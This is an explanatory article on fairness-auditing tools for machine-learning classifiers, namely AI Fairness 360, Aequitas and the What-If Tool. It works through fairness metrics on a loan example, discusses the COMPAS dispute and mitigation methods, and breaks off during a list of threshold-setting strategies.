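# Interactive tools for auditing the fairness of machine-learning models

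## What a fairness audit measures and what an interface adds

Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a caseworker. These models learn patterns from records of past cases and apply them to new people. They can treat groups unequally, for instance because the records reflect past discrimination or describe some groups poorly. A *fairness audit* checks a dataset or model for unjustified differences in how it treats people or groups. An auditor can do this with a few lines of code, but since 2018 companies and researchers have also built interactive tools with charts, sliders and lists of cases. These tools put a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person inspects, judges or corrects what the model does instead of leaving the check to an automatic test.

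The calculations behind the tools are short, but they often produce conflicting results for the same model, and further calculation does not determine which result matters.

### From scores to decisions

Most of the audited models are classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. A classifier usually computes a score first, for example an estimated probability of repayment, from features such as income and existing debts. A bank sets a *decision threshold* and approves everyone who scores above it. In the notation of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the decision Ŷ is 1 if R > t and 0 otherwise, where R is the score and t the threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it approves more applicants who would repay and more who would not.

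Suppose that a bank tests its model on 100 men and 100 women and knows which of them are creditworthy. Among the men, 60 are creditworthy. The model approves 60 men, of whom 54 are creditworthy and 6 are not. Among the women, 50 are creditworthy. The model approves 42 women, of whom 40 are creditworthy and 2 are not. A *confusion matrix* sets the decisions against the truth:

| | Men approved | Men refused | Women approved | Women refused |
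|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy | 54 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Not creditworthy | 6 | 34 | 2 | 48 |

An applicant whom the model approves is a true positive (TP) if creditworthy and a false positive (FP) if not. An applicant whom it refuses is a false negative (FN) if creditworthy and a true negative (TN) if not. Auditors count the applicants in each group and use the counts to calculate rates.

| Rate | Formula | Men | Women |
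|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share truly creditworthy) | (TP + FN) / all | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.88 | 0.88 |

### Metrics that compare groups

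A *fairness metric* is a number that expresses how far a dataset or model departs from one definition of fairness. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented a software library, AIF360, with over 71 metrics for detecting bias. The library's documentation defines differences between groups as the disadvantaged group's rate minus the historically advantaged group's rate, so if women are the disadvantaged group, a negative difference means that women have the lower rate.

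*Statistical parity difference* compares approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | men) = 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18

The *disparate impact ratio* divides the same two rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) / P(Ŷ = 1 | men) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

An audit can reach a different conclusion depending on whether it subtracts one group's rate from the other's or divides them. If a bank approved 1% of women and 2% of men, the difference would be −0.01, which looks negligible, but the ratio would be 0.5.

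Auditors often flag ratios below 0.8. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces this threshold to the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness researchers have since adopted the threshold as a general convention. The rule's legal footing is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution, and in July the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of its guidelines on employee selection.

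Approval rates leave out who could have repaid. *Equal opportunity difference* covers only the creditworthy applicants:

TPR(women) − TPR(men) = 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10

*Average odds difference* brings in the applicants who are not creditworthy as well:

½ × [(FPR(women) − FPR(men)) + (TPR(women) − TPR(men))] = ½ × [(0.04 − 0.15) + (0.80 − 0.90)] = −0.105

The model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, and it also approves women who are not creditworthy less often than men who are not creditworthy, so both gaps have the same sign. If the false positive rate for women had been 0.25, the gaps would have been +0.10 and −0.10 and would have cancelled out, giving a metric of zero. The library also offers a version that uses absolute values, which prevents this cancellation.

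*Predictive parity* starts from the decision and works back to the truth. It requires that approved people be creditworthy equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, women) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, men)

where Y is the true outcome. In the example the two sides are 0.95 and 0.90, so approved women are the better risks. That pattern fits a bank that holds women to a stricter standard, but it does not prove one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a score can mean the same thing for both groups and still miss predictive parity at a given threshold, because the groups' scores have different distributions.

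Whether the model appears fair therefore depends on the measure. Women are approved less often than men, even among creditworthy applicants. Predictive value is higher for women, meaning that approved women are more likely than approved men to be creditworthy. A bank defending the model could report its accuracy, which is 88% for each sex.

### Metrics that compare individuals

All of these metrics concern *group fairness*, the requirement that outcomes or error rates be similar across groups. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. The library measures it with *consistency*, for which AIF360 gives this formula:

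consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

The inner sum runs over the k applicants whose features are most similar to those of applicant i, with k set to five by default. If the bank refused a woman (ŷ = 0) but approved four of her five nearest neighbours, she contributes |0 − 0.8| = 0.8. Consistency is 1 minus the average contribution over all 200 applicants. An auditor cannot calculate it from the confusion matrix alone, because it also requires each person's features and a rule for what counts as similar. A perfect value does not prove that applicants were treated well, since a bank that refused everybody would also score 1.

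*Counterfactual fairness* compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute A. X stands for the person's remaining features, and Ŷ(A←a′) for the decision that would have followed had the attribute been a′. The calculation for a refused woman has three steps. The auditor infers from her record the background factors that nobody observed, sets her sex to male in a causal model, and recomputes everything that depends on sex, perhaps her occupation and income, before recomputing the decision. To edit only the "sex" field in her record is a much weaker test, since her occupation and income would stay as they were. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes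 a related summary figure, the Unfairness Score, which is the share of people whose predicted label would change.

Deleting the protected attribute is also not enough. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but cause no more accidents than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them without recording race. Counterfactual fairness detects this problem, but it requires someone to specify a causal model, which Kusner and colleagues concede is a strong assumption.

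### Why the metrics cannot all agree

Closing the gap between men and women on some metrics can leave gaps on others. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold for women alone and so approves eight more of them, five creditworthy and three not. The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are now both 0.90 for each sex. The false positive rates still differ, at 0.10 for women and 0.15 for men, and so do the approval rates, at 50% and 60%. If the bank then approves 60 women to match the men, at least 10 of them will not be creditworthy, because only 50 women are. The positive predictive value for women would then be at most 0.83.

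The obstacle is the difference in base rates. Chouldechova shows that within any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate and FNR, the false negative rate, equals 1 − TPR. For men p/(1 − p) is 60/40, or 1.5, and for women it is 1. If the predictive values and the false negative rates are equal, the men's false positive rate has to be 1.5 times the women's. In plain words: when one group has the real property more often than another, an imperfect model cannot give its approvals the same reliability in both groups and also make both kinds of error equally often.

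Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a corresponding result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the predicted property. They also required people with the same true outcome to have the same average score in each group. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

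Equal approval rates conflict with equal error rates for the same reason. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage lender where 10% of younger applicants and 33% of older applicants repay. The classifier in the example meets both requirements by approving 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who will not in each age group, so it is no better than a lottery at selecting applicants who will repay.

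The dispute over COMPAS made this conflict widely known. COMPAS is Northpointe's commercial score, which rates from 1 to 10 how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's 2016 analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over two years. A "positive" here is a higher-risk label, which harms the person labeled. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) had received that label, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

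Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* and an academic rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, both rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe based its defence on predictive parity, which ProPublica's own counts largely support. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their numbers right but relied on different metrics. The overall recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. Given those rates, equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

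The base rates are also open to challenge. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it hardly affected the error rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes that there is evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and reports that race causes higher COMPAS scores rather than merely correlating with them. The equation holds for whatever outcomes were recorded, but it doesn't justify the gap if those records reflect where police make arrests more than who breaks the law.

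The result limits an auditor less when the tolerance is larger. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that, with a small margin of error, many models satisfy equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal predictive values together, even when base rates differ moderately. The repaired loan model passes on all three if the bank accepts a gap of five percentage points. However, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate agreement requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so there is less leeway as the groups' base rates diverge. For the mortgage lender's base rates, the factor of 1.5 becomes 4.5.

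*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, certifies a model as fair. Each criterion checks for one kind of difference between the groups' data, and if the groups differ at all, they can differ in some way the list does not cover.

### What is left to judgement

An auditor with all these numbers still has to decide which groups to compare, which metric to rely on, how large a gap to accept, and what caused it. An interface can give people evidence for each decision, including people who do not write code.

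Whether an audit reveals a problem can depend on which groups it compares. If half of the 100 women are under 33, their overall approval rate of 42% could combine 15 approvals among the younger women (30%) with 27 among the older women (54%). Women under 33 are an *intersectional subgroup*, a group defined by two or more attributes, and each additional attribute multiplies the number of such groups. An interface can split the data and redraw the comparison with one click, or search for badly treated subgroups and list them.

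The stakes of a decision can help in choosing a metric. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads. The available data can also narrow the choice. Bargh and colleagues note that statistical parity can be computed without true outcomes. Error rates require them, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An interface can show several metrics side by side and recompute them as the user moves the threshold, so the user can see when improving one worsens another.

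No formula determines how large a gap is acceptable, and the 0.8 threshold is a convention. Counts are more helpful than rates for judging a gap. In the bank's case, an equal opportunity difference of −0.10 means that it refused ten of 50 creditworthy women, when at the men's rate it would have refused five. With so few women in the group, one changed decision moves the rate by two percentage points. Showing counts next to percentages helps keep users from reading too much into results for a small group.

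The cause of a gap is the hardest thing to establish, because a metric measures the gap without explaining it. The bank's model may penalise interrupted careers, or it may have learned from loan officers who distrusted women. Even a gap of zero can mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026) in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, while a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against audit-study data. To help investigate causes, an interface can show a refused applicant beside a similar approved one, or draw a graph of which features influence which. Someone who knows lending then has to judge whether a given influence is legitimate.

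The person auditing a model may not be the one who built it. *Data scientists*, meaning anyone who builds or tests models professionally, can compute an average odds difference without an interface, which mainly saves them time searching and comparing. *Domain experts*, such as loan officers and recruiters, know the decision but not machine learning. A loan officer may recognise that a gap in employment was parental leave but not know what a false positive rate is. *Lay people* have neither kind of expertise, and are often the people the decisions affect. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) observed in *Towards Responsible AI* that most work on fairness interfaces had served data scientists and machine-learning experts. They also warned that the groups may differ in the values behind their idea of fairness as well as in technical skill. A refused applicant and the bank's analyst could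 both read the same confusion matrix correctly and still disagree about whether ten refusals of creditworthy women are too many.

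## AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas: metric libraries with web pages for non-programmers

In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago released Aequitas. Both are free software libraries for fairness audits, and each has a web page for people who do not program. IBM's page demonstrates an audit on data that IBM supplies. The Aequitas page takes a user's own data and returns a verdict for each group.

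### The parts of AI Fairness 360

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) is a Python library that was first released on 14 September 2018, according to piwheels' *aif360*. Bellamy and colleagues built it at IBM Research to help companies use algorithms that had until then existed mainly in research papers. They divided the code into four kinds of components, called classes.

AI Fairness 360's dataset class stores each person's features, outcome and protected attributes together. A user who loads a bank's records must specify which outcome is favourable and which group has historically had the advantage. When an algorithm changes the data, the library creates a new dataset and keeps a pointer to the old one, so an auditor can trace each step.

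Given one dataset, the metric class can compare recorded outcomes between groups, so users can find a gap before training a model. Given two, one with the true outcomes and the other with the model's predictions, it can also compare error rates. Bellamy and colleagues counted 71 metrics, while a news report on the launch, TOP500's *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias*, gave 30. A later guide, O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Understanding and Measuring Bias with AIF 360*, gave 77. The library offers metrics as both differences and ratios. The guide advises users to pick whichever they find more comfortable, since the two convey essentially the same information, but this is poor advice when approval rates are low because the two can then lead to different conclusions.

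The explainer class describes a metric in words. In the first release, it produced either a sentence containing the value or a longer record with the metric's definition and ideal value. Bellamy and colleagues also sketched a more informative explanation for later releases, which would show where in a group a gap occurs. In a set of German credit records, for instance, it would identify people aged 17 to 27 among the younger applicants.

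The algorithm class covers *mitigation*, which means changing the data, the training or the outputs to reduce measured unfairness. Every algorithm takes a dataset and returns an altered one, so the user can apply the same metrics to both.

### Where mitigation can act

AIF360 had nine mitigation algorithms at release, which act at three different stages.

*Pre-processing* changes the training data before a model learns from it. Reweighing, the simplest method, changes only the weight given to each record. Optimized preprocessing edits features and outcomes, within limits on how much any one person's record may change. The disparate impact remover shifts feature values to make the groups more alike but preserves everyone's rank within their group. Learning fair representations re-encodes the records in a form that obscures the protected attribute.

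*In-processing* methods change how the model is trained. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and the first is trained to predict accurately while reducing the second's accuracy as far as possible. The prejudice remover adds a penalty for discrimination to the quantity that training minimises.

*Post-processing* changes a model's outputs but not the model itself. For cases near the decision threshold, where the model is least certain, reject option classification gives the favourable decision to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone else. Equalized odds postprocessing and its calibrated variant flip some decisions at random, at rates calculated to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

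The choice of mitigation algorithm depends first on what the user can change. A bank that trains its own model can intervene at any stage, but one that buys scores from a vendor can only post-process them. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, can give two applicants with the same score different decisions because of their sex, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

### Reweighing with numbers

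Suppose the bank wants to train a new model on the 200 people from the loan example. The records show 60 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women as creditworthy. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, gives everyone with the same sex s and outcome y the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share of records that this combination would make up if sex and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. Half the people are women and 55% of all people are creditworthy, so creditworthy women should make up 27.5% of the records. They make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 27.5/25, or 1.1.

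| Combination | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy men | 60 | 27.5% | 30% | 0.917 | 55 |
| Other men | 40 | 22.5% | 20% | 1.125 | 45 |
| Creditworthy women | 50 | 27.5% | 25% | 1.100 | 55 |
| Other women | 50 | 22.5% | 25% | 0.900 | 45 |

After weighting, 55% of each sex count as creditworthy, and the statistical parity difference in the data goes from −0.10 to zero. The records themselves are unchanged, but during training a mistake about a creditworthy woman now counts more than a mistake about a creditworthy man.

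Bellamy and colleagues demonstrated the method on US census records, counting an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. Among the 31,655 people in the training data, the share of women with such an income was 19.7 percentage points below the share of men, and reweighing brought the gap close to zero. When they applied the same weights to people outside the training data, the gap shrank from 20.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

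Those figures describe the weighted data, not a model's decisions. A model trained on that data can still favour men, because reweighing leaves features such as occupation unchanged. Reweighing also removes the gap in the records regardless of its cause. This may undo some of the loan officers' prejudice if the records contain their past verdicts, but if the records contain actual repayments, the bank is training its model on base rates that differ from those of its real applicants.

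### How the nine algorithms compared

Bellamy and colleagues tested the algorithms on the census data (45,222 records), the COMPAS data (6,167) and the German credit data (1,000). They split each dataset at random 25 times, each time using 50% to train a classifier, 20% to set its threshold and 30% to test it. They reported the mean and standard deviation of four metrics across the splits: statistical parity difference, disparate impact ratio, average odds difference and equal opportunity difference.

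On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized preprocessing narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification narrowed them considerably but lost a lot of accuracy, and Bellamy and colleagues called it brittle. The two equalized odds methods had little effect. Results on the COMPAS data were more mixed, although reweighing and reject option classification again did well.

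The four metrics tended to move together. None of them measures predictive parity, so the comparison does not cover the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute.

The spread across the 25 splits matters at least as much to an auditor as the ranking. Fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy did, and they varied most on the German credit data, whose 1,000 records leave only 300 people for testing. Accuracy averages over all 300, but a fairness metric compares subsets of them. In a group of 60 people with a true approval rate of 70%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about six percentage points from chance, compared with less than one in a group of 4,000. An auditor who tests a small dataset on a single split could easily credit an algorithm with an improvement that came from chance.

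### The web demonstration

Visitors to IBM's web page first choose one of three built-in datasets. The next screen shows charts of five metrics for each of two protected attributes. Colours mark which values count as fair and which count as biased, and an overlay gives further detail. Visitors then pick a mitigation algorithm, and a final report compares the metrics before and after mitigation.

An early mock-up required visitors to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics before seeing any result. Bellamy and colleagues found that this overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because they were not yet equipped to make those choices. IBM therefore kept only the choice of dataset on the first screen. The simpler design is easier to follow, but IBM has already decided which groups to compare and which metrics to show, and those are among the hardest decisions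 in an audit.

The demonstration runs the library's real code. For each new request, the server splits the chosen dataset, trains a logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted features), calculates the metrics and applies the mitigation algorithm. It stores the result for the next visitor who makes the same choices. Visitors therefore see the result of only one run, and can't see how much the results varied across the 25 splits.

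When it was published in 2018, the service worked only with the three built-in datasets and logistic regression. A loan officer could use it to learn what an audit involves but could not audit her own bank's model. Bellamy and colleagues mentioned uploads as a possible extension, but later descriptions give no sign that IBM added them. LF AI, the foundation that now hosts the project, only invites readers to try a demo. The OECD's catalogue entry, *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)*, describes the web pages as a "gentle introduction" and refers data scientists to the tutorials. Anyone who wants to audit their own model with AIF360 apparently still has to write code.

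### Aequitas: from upload to verdict

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy released in May 2018. It was designed for data scientists, who would compare the biases of candidate models during development, and for policymakers, who would audit a finished model before accepting it and at regular intervals afterwards.

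Aequitas needs only a table with one row per person, containing the model's output, the true outcome and the attributes to compare. As *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023) points out, this makes it suitable for outside auditors, who may have no access to the model itself. Users can work in Python, on the command line or in a web application. DSSG's *Running the webapp locally*, part of the project's documentation, lists the steps in the web version:

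1. The user uploads the table as a CSV file.
2. The application finds the attributes in the file, and the user chooses which to audit.
3. The user picks a reference group for each attribute. This can be the largest group, the group with the lowest value on the metric, or any other group.
4. The user selects metrics and sets a fairness threshold.

Uploading data is an obstacle for a clinic or bank with confidential records. *Running the webapp locally* on the user's own computer avoids the upload, but installing it requires a command line, which many of the policymakers it is intended for will never have used.

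To reach a verdict, Aequitas divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate and checks whether the ratio falls within a permitted range:

τ ≤ ratio ≤ 1/τ

The tolerance τ is the user's fairness threshold. Setting it to 0.8 gives the familiar four-fifths convention and a permitted range from 0.8 to 1.25. With men as the reference group, the loan example gives these verdicts for women:

| Rate | Women | Men | Ratio | Verdict at τ = 0.8 | Verdict at τ = 0.9 |
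|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Fail | Fail |
| False negative rate (creditworthy people whom the model refused) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | Fail | Fail |
| False omission rate (refused people who were creditworthy) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.15 | Pass | Fail |

The last two rates are based on the same ten women and six men. The false negative rate divides each count by the number of creditworthy people in that group, and the false omission rate divides it by the number of refused people. Because of this difference alone, the model passes at the usual tolerance on one rate and fails on the other.

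In the report, each row is a group, such as women, and each column is a metric. Green bars mark groups with no measured bias on that metric, and red bars mark groups that fare worse than the reference group. A policymaker can read this quickly, but the colours depend only on the ratio of the group's metric to the reference group's, not on how many people are in the group. On a dataset as small as the German credit records, a bar could change colour by chance.

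### The fairness tree

Before the release, Saleiro and colleagues asked data scientists and policymakers to try Aequitas on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on how to connect them to their problem. IBM had run into the same difficulty and removed the choice of metric from its demonstration. Saleiro's team kept the choice and worked with policymakers on a *fairness tree*, a diagram of questions that leads users to a suitable metric.

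The tree's questions are about policy rather than statistics, such as whether anyone will act on the model's predictions and whether that action will help or hurt people. If a high score leads to a fine, a false positive harms someone, so the user should compare false positive rates or false discovery rates (the share of selected people whom the model should not have selected). If a high score leads to housing assistance, the people harmed are those the model misses, so the user should compare false negative rates or false omission rates. The tree turns a technical question into one that an official can answer, though this assumes that officials agree about what counts as help.

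The choice of metric also depends on how many people the programme can reach. In one audit that Saleiro and colleagues describe, a large US city wanted to offer preventive support to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000. A random choice would have been right 4.4% of the time, which implies about 17,600 future reoffenders. The model was right about 73% of the 150 people it chose, or roughly 110, so it necessarily missed more than 99% of those who would reoffend. The false negative rate is then close to 100% for every group and is no use for comparing them, so Saleiro and colleagues compared false omission rates instead. These were 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6, which counts as unfair at the usual tolerance.

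That verdict is not very informative, because with so few places, a group's false omission rate is almost identical to its base rate. The published percentages imply that the data included about 90,000 African Americans. If the city had given all 150 places to African Americans who would reoffend, the group's false omission rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. No selection of 150 people could have turned the red bar green. The result reflected a shortage of places and a difference between the groups' recorded reoffending rates, and a better model could not fix either problem.

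A second audit concerned a model that predicts which patients of an HIV clinic will drop out of care. Saleiro and colleagues compared it with a set of rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgement, and concluded that biases were much more pronounced in the rules. Their false omission rates support this for race but hardly for sex:

| False omission rate | Clinician-style rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
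| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Ratio, men to women | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| African American patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Ratio, white to African American | 1.39 | 1.19 |

The model missed fewer patients in every group than the rules it would replace. By the tool's measure, the racial disparity came within the permitted range, but the disparity between men and women stayed the same. Comparing a model with current practice is still a sensible use of an audit, because a clinic that rejects the model goes back to the rules.

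### Aequitas Flow

Aequitas originally measured bias but did not correct it. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 mitigation methods, covering pre-, in- and post-processing. One post-processing method sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize false positive rates while keeping the overall share of people selected fixed.

The other main addition is a pipeline for experiments. It trains models with different methods and settings on the user's own dataset or one of eleven built-in ones, and audits each model. According to DSSG, a small experiment trains ten models per method and a large one trains 100. A chart plots every model by performance and fairness and highlights the *Pareto frontier*, the models that no other model beats on both counts. A second chart compares the methods with confidence intervals, which address the problem of lucky data splits seen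 in the IBM comparison.

Jesus and colleagues argue that AIF360 makes such experiments hard because users need other packages to split data or tune models, and some of its components behave inconsistently. Their additions to Aequitas require Python, and they name practitioners and researchers as the intended users. The project's description still mentions policymakers, but the new features offer little to officials who relied on the web application and the fairness tree.

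### Maintainers and latest releases

IBM handed AIF360 over to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI projects, in July 2020. Version 0.6.1, released on 8 April 2024, was still the latest on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, in October 2026. That version added a method for detecting bias against subgroups, according to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes*. The number of mitigation algorithms has grown, and the OECD's catalogue entry lists 15.

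Aequitas now belongs to Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), which is based in Pittsburgh according to ecosyste.ms' *aequitas*. The latest version of the tool, 1.0.0, came out on 30 January 2024 according to Safety CLI's *Aequitas*, and PyPI's *Aequitas* page still listed that version in May 2026. Bellamy and colleagues noted in 2018 that the licence ruled out commercial use. Aequitas has since moved to the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so banks and employers as well as public agencies can use it.

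## The What-If Tool: editing cases and moving decision thresholds

Google's What-If Tool stays connected to the model, so a user can change an applicant's record, rerun the model and compare the scores, whereas AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas calculate metrics from predictions already made. Google released it on 11 September 2018 as a free part of TensorBoard, the web dashboard for its machine-learning library TensorFlow. It also runs in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. Wexler (2018) explained in *The What-If Tool* that developers had been writing one-off code for each such experiment, which was slow and excluded non-programmers.

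The tool treats the model as a black box, sending in records and reading the scores that come back. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it on US census data. They loaded records for 500 people and two models, a neural network and a simpler linear classifier, which predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The interface has three tabs, called Features, Datapoint Editor and Performance + Fairness.

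### Inspecting the data and editing a record

The Features tab charts each feature's values and can sort the features by how unevenly their values are spread. Capital gains stand out in the census data because about 90% of people have none and a few have up to $100,000. The tab also shows which groups are scarce. In *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a tutorial by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, over 3,300 of the 5,000 test records are for men and over 4,200 are for white people. PAIR warns that a model is more likely to be wrong about under-represented groups, though women in this dataset are an exception.

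The Datapoint Editor draws each person as a dot, which the user can position and colour by any feature or by the model's output. With two models loaded, it plots one model's scores against the other's, so people on whom the models disagree lie far from the diagonal. Wexler and colleagues picked one such person, who had capital gains of $3,411. The linear model predicted a high income, but the neural network's score was 0.336. When they changed the gains to $20,000 and reran the models, the network's score rose to 0.991 and its prediction changed to high income.

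They then used the tool to find the most similar person for whom the network predicted a high income. This person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. That was puzzling, since raising capital gains had just raised the score.

A *partial dependence plot*, which shows how the score changes as one feature varies and the rest of the record stays fixed, explained the puzzle. The network had learned that small gains indicate a low income and large gains a high one, while zero indicates neither. In the linear model, the score rose steadily with the gains. By default, the tool tests ten evenly spaced values between a feature's minimum and maximum. For a range of zero to $100,000, the values are about $11,000 apart, so a user interested in gains of a few thousand dollars would need to enter a narrower range. The tool can also average the plot over all loaded records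 to show whether a pattern holds beyond one person.

### Finding the most similar person

To find the nearest person with the opposite prediction, the tool measures the distance between two records a and b:

distance = Σ (numeric features) |aᵢ − bᵢ| / σᵢ + Σ (differing categories) Σᵥ pᵥ²

σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i across the dataset, and pᵥ is the share of records with value v. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two randomly drawn records have the same value. If the two people have the same value for a categorical feature, that feature adds nothing to the distance between them.

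Suppose two people's records match except for sex and a five-hour difference in weekly working hours. If the standard deviation of weekly hours is 12.5, the difference in hours adds 5/12.5 = 0.40 to the distance between them. In a dataset that is 67% male and 33% female, the difference in sex adds 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56, so the total distance is 0.96. Users can instead choose to take the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, which gives 0.69.

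The rule for categories affects which people the search returns. A difference in sex counts as a distance of 0.56 here, but a difference in occupation would count as only 0.10 if there were ten equally common occupations. The nearest match is therefore more likely to have another occupation than to be of the other sex, and an auditor looking for sex discrimination may never see the pair that would reveal it. Google PAIR's *What-If Tool* documentation explains that users can supply their own distance function in a notebook. An auditor could write one that accepts only matches of the other sex.

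Wexler and colleagues call the match a "counterfactual", but they caution that researchers who study causation use the word differently. The match is another real person, who may also differ from the first in ways nobody recorded. Comparing the two does not establish which difference changed the prediction, let alone what would have happened to the first person in other circumstances.

Editing one field in a record shows how the model responds to that field when the others stay the same. Changing "female" to "male" in an applicant's record is therefore a weaker test than counterfactual fairness, which also adjusts whatever depends on sex. If the score doesn't change, the model does not respond to that field for that applicant, but her sex may still have lowered her score by affecting her work history.

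### Comparing groups

In the Performance + Fairness tab, the user selects the column that holds the true outcome and then slices the data by one feature, such as sex, or two, such as sex and race. Each slice has its own accuracy, confusion matrix and threshold slider. It also has an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

In Google PAIR's tutorial, the model predicts a high income for 28% of men and 10% of women, and it is more accurate for women. The higher accuracy is not evidence that the model treats women well, because few women in the data have a high income and a model can be right about most of them by predicting a low income.

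The user has to choose which slices to inspect, whereas FairVis, a later tool, searches for disadvantaged subgroups automatically. Slices also shrink quickly as the user divides the data by more attributes. The 500 people in the demonstration include 161 women, and dividing them further by race leaves some groups with very few members.

### The cost ratio

Before the tool can choose a threshold, the user has to state how bad each kind of error is. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* defines the *cost ratio* as the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. The tutorial suggests a low ratio, such as 0.25, for a medical screening test, where follow-up tests catch false alarms. It suggests a high ratio, such as 3, for a face-recognition lock on a front door.

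If a score p were an exact probability of repayment, the best threshold would follow from the cost ratio r. Approving an applicant would cost (1 − p) × r on average, and refusing her would cost p. Approval is cheaper when

p > r / (1 + r)

This gives a threshold of 0.50 for a ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2. The tool instead searches for the threshold with the lowest total cost on the loaded records. In the tutorial it finds 0.40 and 0.77, which differ from the first pair because real scores are not exact probabilities. Google PAIR advises checking such a threshold on a larger test set before using it.

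### Five ways to set thresholds

Five buttons set the thresholds automatically, each by a different strategy:

- *Single threshold* uses the cheapest threshold for everyone together.
- *Group thresholds* uses the cheapest threshold for each group separately.
- *Demographic parity* equalises approval rates.
- *Equal opportunity* equalises true positive rates.
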